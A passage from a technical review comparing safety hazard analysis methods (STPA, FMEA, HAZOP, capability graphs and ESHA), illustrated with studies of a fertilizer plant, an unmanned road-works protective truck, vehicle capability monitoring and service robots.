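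Some published results support the claim. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of a Japanese unmanned cargo spacecraft in which STPA found all the causes in the official fault tree analysis and some others. In another study, of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, analysts using STPA identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues observe that the people who had so far compared STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA had invented STPA or helped develop it. That is a good reason to want comparisons by others, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

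#### A fertilizer plant

Leveson's 2026 paper gives most weight to a comparison that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. The comparison examined the carbon dioxide removal system of a real fertilizer plant, which had both automatic and human controls. Before the plant opened, a team of experienced specialists carried out a HAZOP, which independent reviewers checked. The team produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, interlocks and procedures.

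The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP team had not identified how a seal gas valve needed to behave when another unit, the methanator, shut down. A second team, which was not told about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened. According to Leveson, this team had less than half the people and time of the HAZOP team, yet it found the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections. Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team did not adequately cover missing logic in the automation, conflicting commands or operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do.

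This is a good result for STPA, especially because its team knew the plant less well. However, the HAZOP had missed the problem that led to the fire before the STPA team began, so on that incident STPA could only match HAZOP or beat it. A fairer test would include plants where HAZOP had caught the important problem, to see whether an STPA team would catch it too.

Leveson also gives no figure for STPA to compare with the 436 HAZOP actions. An analysis that produces more recommendations is more likely to include the right one, but it also makes more work for the plant's engineers. Her reference list appears to include Thomas as an author of the study, in which case the comparison was not fully independent of STPA's developers either.

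#### A collision avoidance system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They took the system's description from patents and published papers. Sulaman had already applied STPA to it in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (2014), which concluded that the method takes moderate effort. Beer, who had experience with safety-critical systems, then did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time, although the researchers only estimated this afterwards.

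Beer's FMEA covered software as well as hardware. For each failure mode he rated severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5, and multiplied them to get a "risk priority number" of up to 125. For example, a software defect might prevent the system from switching back to manual braking. He gave this 5 for severity, 4 for probability and 4 for detection, or

$$5 \times 4 \times 4 = 80$$

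which was the highest score in the analysis. Another failure mode was a wrong estimate of the probability of a collision, possibly because the software did not take conditions in the environment into account. So it is too strong to say that FMEA can only deal with broken parts, though an analyst has to interpret "failure" generously to include such cases.

To compare the results, Sulaman listed the hazards that both methods had found and those that only one had. Beer checked the lists and identified one more hazard that both had found. Sulaman then sorted all the hazards into five groups (component interaction, software, human, component and system errors), because STPA's developers claim that it does better on the first three. The other authors reviewed the work. They concluded that FMEA and STPA gave similar results.

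This is probably the most direct evidence against the claim that STPA is clearly better, but it is not very strong. Each method had a single analyst, so nobody can separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Sulaman also applied STPA partly to learn about it. Leveson complains that many comparisons set experienced HAZOP teams against people new to STPA, and something similar may have happened here with FMEA.

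#### An autonomous container terminal

Heikkilä and colleagues at VTT, a Finnish research centre, compared STPA with HAZOP on a system of autonomous carriers that move shipping containers around a terminal. The carriers share roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and people on foot, so the operators can't simply fence the carriers off as they could in a parcel depot.

Three researchers, one of whom had used STPA before, applied STPA, and two others with HAZOP experience applied HAZOP. The teams agreed on a description of the system and exchanged some ideas at the start, then worked separately for a similar length of time. The comparison relied on the participants' judgement and did not count hazards.

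The two teams found mostly similar scenarios. The overlap is not very surprising because many of the hazards concerned commands that were late or in the wrong order, and HAZOP guidewords such as "early" and "late" closely resemble STPA's categories. HAZOP also lets a team add its own guidewords, which could help with autonomy, but the HAZOP team didn't find any useful new ones.

Heikkilä and colleagues still see an important difference. HAZOP starts from deviations and assumes that the intended design is safe, whereas STPA can handle a system that causes harm while behaving as designed. STPA also makes the analyst state the context of each unsafe action. But it requires more knowledge of the method, and its results are long texts in which the most important problems are hard to spot quickly. They did not conclude that either method was clearly better. They consider STPA a useful complement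 to HAZOP, and possibly even a replacement, but want more research first.

#### Four methods on one emergency brake

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) applies all four methods to an automatic emergency braking system. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, describes a system as connected functions and looks for ways that ordinary variations in several of them could combine to cause trouble. For example, slightly slow detection and a slightly slippery road may each be harmless alone but can cause a crash together.

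Sun and Li evaluated the methods with the "unified theory of acceptance and use of technology", a framework that researchers normally use to explain why people adopt a new technology. It covers factors such as how useful people expect something to be and how much effort it takes. This helps a company choose a method for its engineers, but a method can be popular and easy to use and still miss a fatal hazard. Sun and Li also discuss the advantages of each method and whether the methods could be combined.

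#### What a count of hazards can show

Counts are less informative than they look because analysts can divide the same problem in different ways. Suppose an emergency brake might act too late because of a slow sensor, an overloaded computer, a delayed message or a worn brake. An STPA analyst may record one unsafe control action with four causes, while an FMEA analyst records four failure modes. The FMEA list is longer but covers the same dangers. A researcher matching the lists must decide whether they share one hazard or four, and that decision can determine which method rates better in the comparison.

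A count also gives a harmless stop in a corridor the same weight as a fatal crash. The fertilizer plant shows the danger of relying on counts, since none of the 436 actions would have prevented the fire. Sulaman and colleagues recognise part of the problem and define an effective method as one that identifies many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. Even so, nobody has a complete list of a system's real hazards, so a comparison can show what one team missed and another found, but not how much both missed.

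The comparisons show that STPA differs from FMEA in more than vocabulary, because it gives analysts a natural place to record harm that occurs without a failure. But they don't support the handbook's claim that STPA always finds everything other methods find and more. To measure how much the methods' results differ, researchers would need several teams for each method, with similar experience and equal time, and would have to agree in advance how to match the teams' findings.

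### Systems that change themselves

STPA's generality can also cause problems when an analyst doesn't know how to model the system. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) consider STPA a natural fit for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running, because both STPA and these systems use feedback loops. However, they warn that "blindly applying" STPA without knowing how to model such a system might give an inadequate analysis.

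A self-adaptive system has two parts. The managed system does the work, such as braking a car, and the managing system changes how the managed system does it. Suppose the managing system sets how far from an obstacle the emergency brake engages, according to the road surface. On a dry road this distance is 41 metres, as calculated above. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, it is about 69 metres. If the managing system misclassifies a wet road as dry, the brake does not engage until 41 metres, and the car hits a stationary obstacle at about 30 mph.

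An analyst who draws only the brake controller would still record "brakes too late" as an unsafe control action. But the cause is a second controller, which changed the distance and is easy to miss if it is not in the diagram. Diemert and Weber say that existing methods for self-adaptive systems often leave out the managing system.

They therefore provide a standard control structure that the analyst can adapt. It divides the managing system into parts that monitor, analyse, plan and execute changes, and treats each as a controller. These parts share a store of knowledge, which serves as a common process model. The analyst then classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety:

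- **Type 0** does not affect any safety-critical function. An example would be a change to how the car stores its driving records.
- **Type I** selects from settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions.
- **Type II** selects from settings that are safe only in certain conditions, so the system must check the conditions first. The dry-road braking distance belongs here.
- **Type III** allows settings that engineers did not define in advance or could not show to be safe, so the system has to assess them while it is running.

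The type determines what the analyst must consider when looking for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. For Type II, one question is what happens if the check is wrong or the road changes just after it.

Diemert and Weber applied the extended method to three systems from the literature and concluded that it is applicable. This is weaker than claiming that plain STPA misses hazards in such systems, and they word their warning cautiously. Their argument is still convincing, because an analyst can't learn from STPA's general instructions that a managing system exists. Other researchers have similarly extended STPA for cybersecurity, for human and organisational factors, and for electronic medical records.

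These extensions all keep STPA's four steps, so a supporter could fairly cite them as evidence for the method. An engineer who moves from brakes to medical records does not have to learn a completely new procedure, but does need the additional guidance, so the four steps alone are not enough for a good analysis.

### Capabilities in a control structure

An STPA control structure already contains much of what a capability analysis would examine. For an emergency brake, the capability "slow the car" appears as the braking command, while "detect an obstacle" and "predict its path" appear in the feedback the controller needs to choose that command. The usual deviations of a capability, such as omitted or late detection, lead directly to omitted or late braking. An engineer with a good list of capabilities could probably turn it into a control structure easily, and much of the work would be the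 same in both methods.

The analyst still has to decide what to include, with limited help from STPA. Sharma and colleagues considered only braking, not steering or acceleration, and assumed that predictions of other objects' paths would be available to the brake. They did consider what happens if a prediction is wrong, and these are sensible limits for a study. But path prediction was one of the main problems in Tempe, and an analyst working within these limits would not look far into why it went wrong.

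Leveson lists as an advantage of STPA that engineers can use it from the earliest stage of a project, before a detailed design exists. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very difficult to draw the control structure without a detailed description of the system, and hard to check whether a finished diagram included everything necessary at the right level of detail. They do see a benefit in the difficulty, because being unable to draw part of the diagram may show that nobody has designed that part of the system yet. A list of intended capabilities could help at this stage, since a company usually knows what it wants a machine to do before it knows how the controllers will be arranged.

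The first step has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues concluded that STPA lacks a systematic way to identify accidents and hazards, and they wanted to replace the brainstorming they had relied on. At first they grouped obstacles into types such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and stationary objects. Then they realised that the wind could blow a dustbin into the road, so they regrouped obstacles by capability, into things that can move and things that can't. They made this improvement on their own, and none of STPA's four steps would have led them to it.

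Unplanned abilities are harder still. The office robot strong enough to push open a fire door has commands such as "drive forward" and "stop". An STPA analyst could record "drives forward when a fire door is in the way" as an unsafe control action, but only after thinking of both the door and the robot's strength. This is a minor problem for an emergency brake, which has one command with one obvious purpose. A robot arm may also have only one command, "move to this position", but can use it to lift a cup, knock over a kettle or hold a door shut. These cases do not appear in the control structure unless the analyst adds them from knowledge of the arm and the room it works in.

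## A road-works vehicle analysed skill by skill

When German road crews work on the hard shoulder of a motorway, a truck with a warning device follows them to shield them from traffic. Other trucks sometimes crash into it, and these crashes are a major cause of death among road workers in Germany. The aFAS project therefore set out to build a protective truck with nobody inside. Engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig used the project to try out a hazard analysis that starts from a diagram of what the truck must be able to do. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues first presented the method at a conference in 2016 and describe it in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018).

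### The truck and its four modes

The truck follows a lead vehicle, whose crew does the actual work, at about 10 km/h. It has four operating modes:

- **Manual Mode.** A person drives the truck to the site in the ordinary way.
- **Safe Halt.** The truck stops and stays where it is. It also switches to this mode when something goes wrong.
- **Follow Mode.** The truck keeps to the hard shoulder by its lane markings and stays 80 to 100 metres behind the lead vehicle. This is the main mode.
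- **Coupled Mode.** To pass on- and off-ramps, the truck closes to about 10 metres and copies the lead vehicle's movements, which it receives by radio.

Stopping is safe in every situation the project partners planned for, which is a big advantage over most driverless vehicles. The partners had also wanted the truck to steer around obstacles by using the right-hand lane. According to Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, the partners dropped this feature because it was too difficult for the resources they had.

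Bagschik and colleagues carried out their analysis in the concept phase of ISO 26262, when engineers know what a system should do but have no detailed design. They started from the "item definition", a written description of the truck's functions, its limits and the places where it would work. They found all the techniques suggested in the standard unsuitable. Brainstorming and checklists were too unstructured for the variety of situations, the truck was the first of its kind and had no operating history, and a classical FMEA needs a detailed design. HAZOP was more promising, but its standard guidewords were not made for driving.

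### Drawing the capability graph

The diagram is a capability graph, which the Braunschweig engineers at first called a skill graph. A skill is an activity that the truck must perform to do its job, described without reference to any technical solution. The engineers divide the whole job into smaller activities until they reach the boundaries of the system, then sort the results into seven categories. The system skill, at the top, represents the whole job. Below it are perception, planning and action skills, and the remaining categories are sensors, actuators and input-output devices such as the operator's display.

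Arrows run from each skill to the skills it depends on. "Select relevant object", for example, depends on perceiving objects and on perceiving the boundaries of the hard shoulder, because an object matters only if it is in the truck's way.

Weakness spreads in the opposite direction to the arrows. If worn paint makes the edge of the hard shoulder difficult to see, the truck perceives the boundaries less well. It then becomes worse at judging whether a person is standing in its path or safely on the grass. It also becomes worse at following the hard shoulder, and therefore at its whole job. The graph shows which skills may suffer, but engineers need measurements to learn how much.

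*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a formal study of AI systems, uses capability graphs in which an arrow has a different meaning. There, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to obtain the second. Such a graph can't directly show that a capability needs two others together, as is normally the case in the Braunschweig graph.

### Keywords for each kind of skill

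The next step adapts HAZOP. The analyst examines one perception, planning or action skill, as a chemical engineer would examine a section of pipe, and lists the skill's parameters. For "perceive objects", these include an object's relative position, extent and speed. The analyst then applies keywords to the parameters, using a different set of keywords for each category of skill.

| Category | Keywords | Example of a malfunction |
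|---|---|---|
| Perception | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small | The truck does not recognise an existing object |
| Planning | Not relevant, relevant (object) not, conflicting, physically not possible | The planned path contains a turn that the truck can't make |
| Action | Absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small | The truck steers further than planned |

("Unattended" is probably a slip for "unintended".)

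These keywords supply some of the guidance that Hawkins found missing from HAZOP. "Nonexistent" prompts an analyst to consider cases where the truck detects objects that aren't there, and "physically not possible" makes sense for a plan but not for a sensor reading. However, none of the perception keywords covers time. An analyst could reach "detects the person too late" only by choosing time as a parameter or reading "erroneous" broadly, whereas an ordinary HAZOP has "late" as a guideword.

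Whether a malfunction causes harm depends on the situation, so the analysis also needs scenes. Bagschik and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of the truck and its surroundings, and they deliberately kept the options coarse. The hard shoulder has a solid line, a dashed line, a guardrail or grass at its edges. It holds no object, a solid object such as a car, or a "vulnerable" one. Its width, its curvature and the weather are each "valid" or "invalid", depending on whether they are within the truck's limits. The truck is standing still or driving at 10 or 80 km/h.

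The scenes were coarse for a safety reason. A very detailed scene is rarer than a general one, so it gets a lower exposure rating under ISO 26262 and possibly a lower integrity level. Engineers could make almost any hazard look unimportant by dividing it into enough rare scenes.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which is narrower than defining it as a state or situation that can lead to harm. Bagschik and colleagues quote the ISO definition but also include scenes in which the truck is working properly but is outside its limits, for example in weather it was not designed for.

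### From a skill to a hazardous event

The skill "Select relevant object" illustrates the steps of the analysis. Its parameter is the object, and applying a planning keyword to it gives the malfunction "relevant object not considered". A database then combines this malfunction with an operating mode and a scene. In the paper's example, the truck is in Follow Mode at 10 km/h, with a solid line on its left, grass on its right and traffic moving alongside. Width, curvature and weather are all valid, and a vulnerable object is on the hard shoulder. Experts classified the event as hazardous because the object could be a person or an animal, which the truck would injure unless it stopped.

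This event can occur without any part breaking, since the truck may detect a person correctly and then treat them as irrelevant. The entry doesn't give a cause, so somebody still has to investigate why this might happen.

In a separate analysis, the project's experts worked through the truck's functions in a series of meetings, without using the database. Stolte and colleagues published the full results. The entry closest to such an event describes a truck in Follow Mode that doesn't react to an obstacle while a person stands between the two. The experts rated severity S2 because they expected serious but not fatal injuries at such a low speed. They chose exposure E2 because obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and controllability C1 because the person can easily step aside. The three ratings add up to 5, so the event needs only ordinary quality management.

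This low rating depends heavily on the person being able to move. Someone injured in a breakdown may be unable to step aside, and changing controllability to C3 would raise the total to 7, or ASIL A. If the experts also considered that a truck could crush someone to death against a parked car, severity would be S3 and the result ASIL B. Neither the capability graph nor the coarse scene, which has a single category for everything vulnerable, shows which person the experts should assume.

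The experts' analysis also shows how difficult it is to keep implementation details out of the concept phase. They had meant to consider only the automated functions, but the planned design gave the new control unit access to the steering and brakes. The truck could therefore brake by itself and lock its wheels in Manual Mode, while a person was driving it at full speed. The experts rated this event ASIL D and noted in their table that the planned technical implementation makes the malfunction possible. Someone who knew only that the truck must be able to brake could have listed unwanted braking, but would have had little reason to connect it with Manual Mode.

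### 21,312 combinations

Bagschik and colleagues identified 16 functions with 37 malfunctions. Their text gives 145 scenes, but the totals fit 144, since

$$37 \times 144 = 5{,}328$$

is the number of events the database generated for each mode. It then filtered out those that made no sense, and experts assessed the rest.

| Mode | Generated | Relevant | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
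| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

Much of the filtering is uncontroversial. The database removed 2,664 events from each automated mode because they involved driving at 80 km/h, which the truck does only with a human driver. It also removed contradictions, such as a failure to recognise an object in a scene with no object.

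Another filter removed every event with more than one malfunction or exceeded limit, following ISO 26262's practice of considering single failures. This is harder to defend for perception, where one failure can cause another. The database counts weather outside the truck's limits as one failure and a missed object as another, so the filter removes the case where the truck misses a person in weather it can't handle, even though bad weather is a likely reason for missing someone.

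The remaining 1,462 events are also very repetitive. For example, the width of the hard shoulder doesn't affect how well the truck accelerates, but the database still generated separate events for valid and invalid widths. Bagschik and colleagues suggest grouping scenes that are equivalent for a particular skill, but add that it would be difficult to prove that such grouping never loses a dangerous event.

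A large number of events does not make the list complete either, because the database can combine only the skills, malfunctions and scene elements that people have entered. Bagschik and colleagues say that they can't prove completeness and know of no way to measure it. They planned to compare their hazards with those found by a team of experts, but Stolte and colleagues do not make this comparison in their paper. They say only that the method is still unproven and that people must assess each generated scenario by hand. Nine years after the first presentation, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) still reported that no hazard identification approach known to its authors could be called complete, even for a system restricted to traffic jams.

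This step makes little use of the arrows in the graph. The database needs a list of skills, their categories and the modes in which each is active, and the paper refers to the same item as a "skill" in one place and a "function" in another. A good functional breakdown with the same keywords would probably have produced much the same events. Pandey and colleagues later used Stolte and colleagues' procedure for their parcel depot, working from functional requirements without a graph.

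Bagschik and colleagues warn that vehicles with a wider range of functions may need more detailed skill categories before the keywords are usable. They expected a car in a city to produce a huge number of events and wanted better ways to reduce that number. In 2020, members of the same group proposed in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* that analysts start from deviations in behaviour that an outside observer could see, such as a car leaving its lane, instead of from individual malfunctions. A bad steering command and a misperceived lane marking can then share one entry, so experts have fewer scenarios to examine. This is a sensible way to save work, but it moves hazard identification away from the internal skills that made the graph distinctive.

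### From a safety goal to a measurement

The arrows become more useful when engineers write requirements. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, use the graph for this purpose and also to monitor the vehicle while it drives. They distinguish a skill, which is an activity, from an ability, which is how well the vehicle can perform that activity in its current condition and situation. (The group later used "capability" for both.)

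The experts' analysis of the truck produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. Nolte and colleagues follow one hazard, in which the truck leaves the hard shoulder and enters moving traffic. If it does so with its wheels turned fully to the left, the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which give ASIL D. Motorway bends are gentle, so the engineers could limit the steering angle to 3 degrees without affecting normal operation. The truck would then drift into the lane slowly enough for other drivers to react, which lowers the controllability rating to C1 and the remaining hazard to ASIL B. The steering limit itself still has to meet ASIL D, but it is much easier to build to that standard than lane perception is.

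The safety goal for the remaining hazard is to keep a safe distance from the left lane marking. Nolte and colleagues assign it to the skill "follow hard shoulder" as a requirement to stay at least 0.28 metres from the marking. They then follow the arrow down to "control lateral dynamics", where the requirement becomes a maximum overshoot of 0.28 metres.

The second requirement guarantees the first only under certain conditions. If the truck aims to drive at a distance $D$ from the marking, may overshoot by 0.28 metres and may misjudge the marking's position by $e$, then

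$$D - 0.28 - e \geq 0.28$$

so it has to aim for at least 0.56 metres plus the perception error. With an error of 0.1 metres, this comes to 0.66 metres. Nolte and colleagues do recognise that the controller depends on perception, and they want the truck to monitor the uncertainty of its position estimates. The graph is helpful here because it shows that two lower skills share one safety margin. It doesn't tell engineers how to divide the margin between them.

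### Building graphs automatically

Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021) report in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* that experts drawing graphs by hand forgot crucial skills or dependencies and could not clearly tell when a graph was complete. Changing the graphs was also a problem because a vehicle needs one for each manoeuvre and these overlap. An engineer who alters a skill in one graph may have to alter it in several others.

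Jatzkowski and colleagues therefore automated part of the work. Experts draw a small base graph for each behaviour, containing only the skills it always requires. To keep in lane, for example, a vehicle must perceive the course of the lane, estimate its own position and motion, plan a path and control its sideways movement. The experts also record which further skills each feature of the surroundings requires. An engineer then selects the features of the operational design domain, such as solid and dashed lane markings, and the software adds "perceive solid lane markings", "perceive dashed lane markings" and the skills these depend on. If the domain changes, the engineer regenerates the graph.

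The group also revised its seven categories. It replaced "sensors" and "actuators" with data acquisition and actuation, reasoning that a sensor, like an eye, is not a skill. It also replaced input-output devices with behavioural skills, which describe what the vehicle visibly does.

Experts reviewed the generated graphs and found no missing skills or dependencies. When Jatzkowski and colleagues compared some of the generated graphs with hand-drawn ones, the hand-drawn graphs had inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, rarely, missing skills. This is good evidence that the software reduces careless errors. It is weaker evidence that the graphs are complete, because experts also supplied the knowledge the software uses, and a skill they all overlooked would be missing from every graph.

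For simplicity, Jatzkowski and colleagues left out temporary changes to the road, including road works, so the software could not have generated a full graph for the group's own protective truck. They also left out weather, because it affects how well a vehicle performs a skill but not whether it needs the skill. This makes sense for drawing the graph, but a hazard analyst has to consider weather, such as rain that hides lane markings.

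The software also produces more detail than some uses need, such as a separate perception skill for every type of traffic sign. A graph may also contain alternatives, such as reading the lane from a map and seeing it with a camera, although one may be enough. Jatzkowski and colleagues expect engineers to prune the graph later. An engineer who forgets could treat the loss of a backup as the loss of the whole capability.

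### Monitoring capabilities on the road

A vehicle can also use a capability graph to determine what it is still fit to do. In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for a research vehicle with a separate electric motor for each wheel. Hardware and software are at the bottom of the graph, and the vehicle can measure their condition. The capabilities "accelerate", "decelerate" and "estimate motion" are further up, and all three contribute to controlling the vehicle's speed.

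Each element can be "good", "probably good", "probably bad" or "bad". Experts wrote rules for how the elements affect one another, and the software turned these into a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each state is from the measurements. It then combines the four probabilities into a single score,

$$b = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + 0.33\,p_2 - 0.33\,p_3 - p_4)$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of "good" and $p_4$ that of "bad". A capability that is certainly good scores 100%, and one that is certainly bad scores 0%.

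Schubert and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation by adding faults to data recorded from the vehicle. The score for "accelerate" dropped from 90% to about 63% when one motor failed, and to about 37% when two failed. They then made the vehicle's position estimate less certain, as might happen when buildings block satellite signals. With this uncertainty and one failed motor, the score for controlling speed while continuing to drive fell as low as 34%. The score for stopping stayed much higher, because the vehicle doesn't need to accelerate to stop. If the vehicle rules out manoeuvres that score below 50%, as Schubert and colleagues tentatively suggest, it can only stop.

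The results of 63% and 37% are less objective than they look, because they are mostly the experts' opinions converted into numbers. The experts had decided in advance that three working motors out of four were "probably good" and two were "probably bad". The formula gives 66.5% for certainty of "probably good" and 33.5% for certainty of "probably bad", close to the actual results. The experts also have to judge every combination of states, and four motors with four states each already have 256. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are valid only for this one scenario and that writing rules for many scenarios would be impractical.

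More recent work replaces some of the opinions with data. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) considers one capability, following a planned path with damaged steering or motors. The researchers simulated 33,300 drives, combining 222 road segments from Braunschweig with 15 manoeuvres and 10 levels of damage. They trained a neural network to predict a range for how far the vehicle would stray sideways, then used 4,000 other drives to adjust the ranges so that at least 90% would contain the true value.

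Ranges that are right 90% of the time on average can be right less often on particular roads. With a single adjustment for all roads, the ranges were right 94.3% of the time on straighter segments but only 84.8% on more curved ones. When Reuter and colleagues adjusted the two groups separately, the ranges for each were right close to 90% of the time.

In their example, a parked car blocks the lane and the vehicle has about 0.75 metres to spare on each side. With heavy damage, the predicted upper limit is 0.87 metres for the sharpest lane change, which the vehicle rejects, and 0.56 metres for a gentler one, which is acceptable. These figures are much more informative than a vague warning, and an engineer can check them against the road. But the results come only from simulation, and the guarantee doesn't extend to conditions unlike those in the data. Reuter and colleagues also stress that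 the method can't assess how well the vehicle perceives moving objects or anticipates their behaviour, both central problems in Tempe.

Perception is harder to monitor because a vehicle can't count the people it fails to detect. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers would like to know the probability of a missed detection, but the vehicle has to rely on substitutes, such as the perception software's own uncertainty, the time of day or the weather. Choosing these substitutes requires people who know how the software works. A change of technology may therefore require new ways to monitor pedestrian detection, even though the requirement to detect pedestrians may stay the same.

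### One graph for all driving

The Braunschweig graphs each cover a particular vehicle or manoeuvre. Pfab, Gehrke and Diermeyer (2024), in *How to Drive*, tried to draw a single graph of everything that driving on public roads requires, whether the driver is a person in the car, a remote operator or a computer. The three researchers work at the Technical University of Munich. (They use "ability" roughly where Nolte and colleagues use "skill", following an early translation that had reversed the two words.)

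To avoid relying on their own list of abilities, they took six published descriptions of the driving task, ranging from a psychological model of human information processing to an overview of self-driving software. They converted each into a graph and reworded the entries to suit any driver. For example, "listen to the navigation system" became "obtain navigation information". They then merged identical abilities and grouped similar ones. Combining six sources is a reasonable precaution, since an ability missing from one description may appear in another.

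An arrow in their graph means that one ability's quality depends on another's, not that information flows between them. Their example is reading a book, which requires recognising words and understanding sentences. Understanding sentences needs words as input, but a person who misreads the words can still understand the resulting sentence. The graph therefore has no arrow between these two abilities, although reading depends on both. A hazard analyst can't rely on such arrows to trace how a perception error reaches the planner.

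Pfab and colleagues checked the graph against a manoeuvre from the German driving test, an open-source self-driving program and a case in which a remote operator helps a stuck vehicle. The graph covered most of what they looked for and included abilities missing from the program's published overview, such as perceiving sounds and the state of the road surface. It did not explicitly list driving on the right-hand side of the road, so they had to treat this as part of obeying traffic rules. In the remote-operation case, they assumed the vehicle had every ability in full, so the check could show that the graph listed the necessary abilities, but not how well a real vehicle would need to perform them.

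They call the graph exhaustive to the best of their knowledge, which is a strong claim to base on three checks they did themselves. Engineers can still use the graph to look for gaps in their own lists. To turn it into a hazard analysis, they would have to add malfunctions and scenes for every kind of road and weather. The protective truck needed 21,312 combinations for a slow drive along the hard shoulder.

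## Service robots and hazards outside the task

The Braunschweig engineers drew their capability graph by dividing the truck's job into smaller activities. A robot in a café or care home also meets things unrelated to its job, such as a guide dog, a spilled drink or a visitor's child, and such a graph may omit the capabilities it needs to handle them. Researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem in 2011 and devised a method that starts from the robot's surroundings. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) call it Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*.

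### A robot waiter analysed task by task

The laboratory was helping to write ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and wanted to find more hazards for the standard's list. Its researchers designed, on paper, a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and deliver it. They divided this job into tasks and, over six sessions, applied the guidewords of SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for computer systems. The guidewords are omission, commission (doing something when it isn't wanted), early, late, coarse (an impossible value) and subtle (a possible but wrong value).

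For the task "pick up drink", the team found that the arm might hit the table, knock over other drinks or grip the cup too weakly. One resulting requirement was proximity sensors around the arm. These results were useful, but the discussion kept drifting from the guidewords. The team couldn't judge how serious a failure was without knowing what the robot might run into. For example, a robot waiter that crosses the room too fast might knock over a chair or hit a child.

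The guidewords applied to the robot's internal design, so the only outside things they covered were those already in the tasks, such as drinks and tables. Dogramadzi and colleagues worried that a guideword list that looks complete could lead a manufacturer to think its hazard analysis is complete too. They noticed the same gap in a published analysis of a walking-support robot that drives itself across a room to its user. The analysis listed no hazards from anything else that might be in the room. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) likewise describes a method for hazards that arise from a robot's tasks and its interactions with people.

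Analysts can still think of a child during a SHARD session, and the Bristol team evidently did. Harper (2022), in *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the older methods as "not impossible, just unhelpful" for this purpose. Harper is one of ESHA's developers, and this seems a fair statement of the case for ESHA.

The team used the term "non-mission interaction" for an encounter with something that has no part in the robot's task. They suspected that handling these encounters might be most of what an autonomous robot has to do. They also suggested using this requirement to distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones. Designers of automatic systems either clear the surroundings in advance or leave unexpected events to a human supervisor. Driverless railways are automatic by that test, but McDermid and colleagues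 count the Docklands Light Railway as autonomous.

### Surveying the surroundings

Harper summarises the procedure in three steps:

1. Survey the environment for everything the robot might have to interact with, whether or not anyone intended it to be there.
2. For each thing, identify the interactions that the robot needs for its mission or simply to keep operating.
3. Identify the harmful events that could result, what the robot must do to avoid them, and the design features that this requires.

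An operational domain model might contain many of the same entries, but analysts using ESHA deliberately look for things with no role in the mission. They search by category because they could not list every object individually.

| Class | Categories | Examples from a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Corridor, polished floor, full-height mirror, leaking gas |
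| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces and volumes; volumes may be fixed, movable or moving | Noisy washing machine, cable, spilled marbles, waste bin |
| Agents | Automatic machines, autonomous machines, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, cat, visiting child |

The shapes reflect how objects might appear to the robot's sensors. A cable looks like a line, and a spill looks like a surface. Agents are things that move with a purpose, so a cat is an agent and a rolling ball is not.

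Some of these categories would have helped with problems that other methods left to chance. ESHA has a category for objects that move without a purpose, such as Sharma and colleagues' windblown dustbin. "Movable" includes anything the robot itself could push, so someone analyzing a strong office robot has a reason to consider fire doors.

The analyst then writes down how each interaction should normally go and how it could fail. In a trial with a search-and-rescue robot, the prompts were "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". For a burning room, failure to interact meant the robot did not find the fire, and too much interaction meant it drove into the fire.

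Safety measures come in three kinds. Inherent measures, such as soft materials or weak motors, make an encounter harmless. Safeguards are actions the robot takes, such as stopping before a collision. Instructions describe what users should avoid. A safeguard often requires a capability that nobody had listed, so a survey of the surroundings can add to the robot's required capabilities.

### Three small trials

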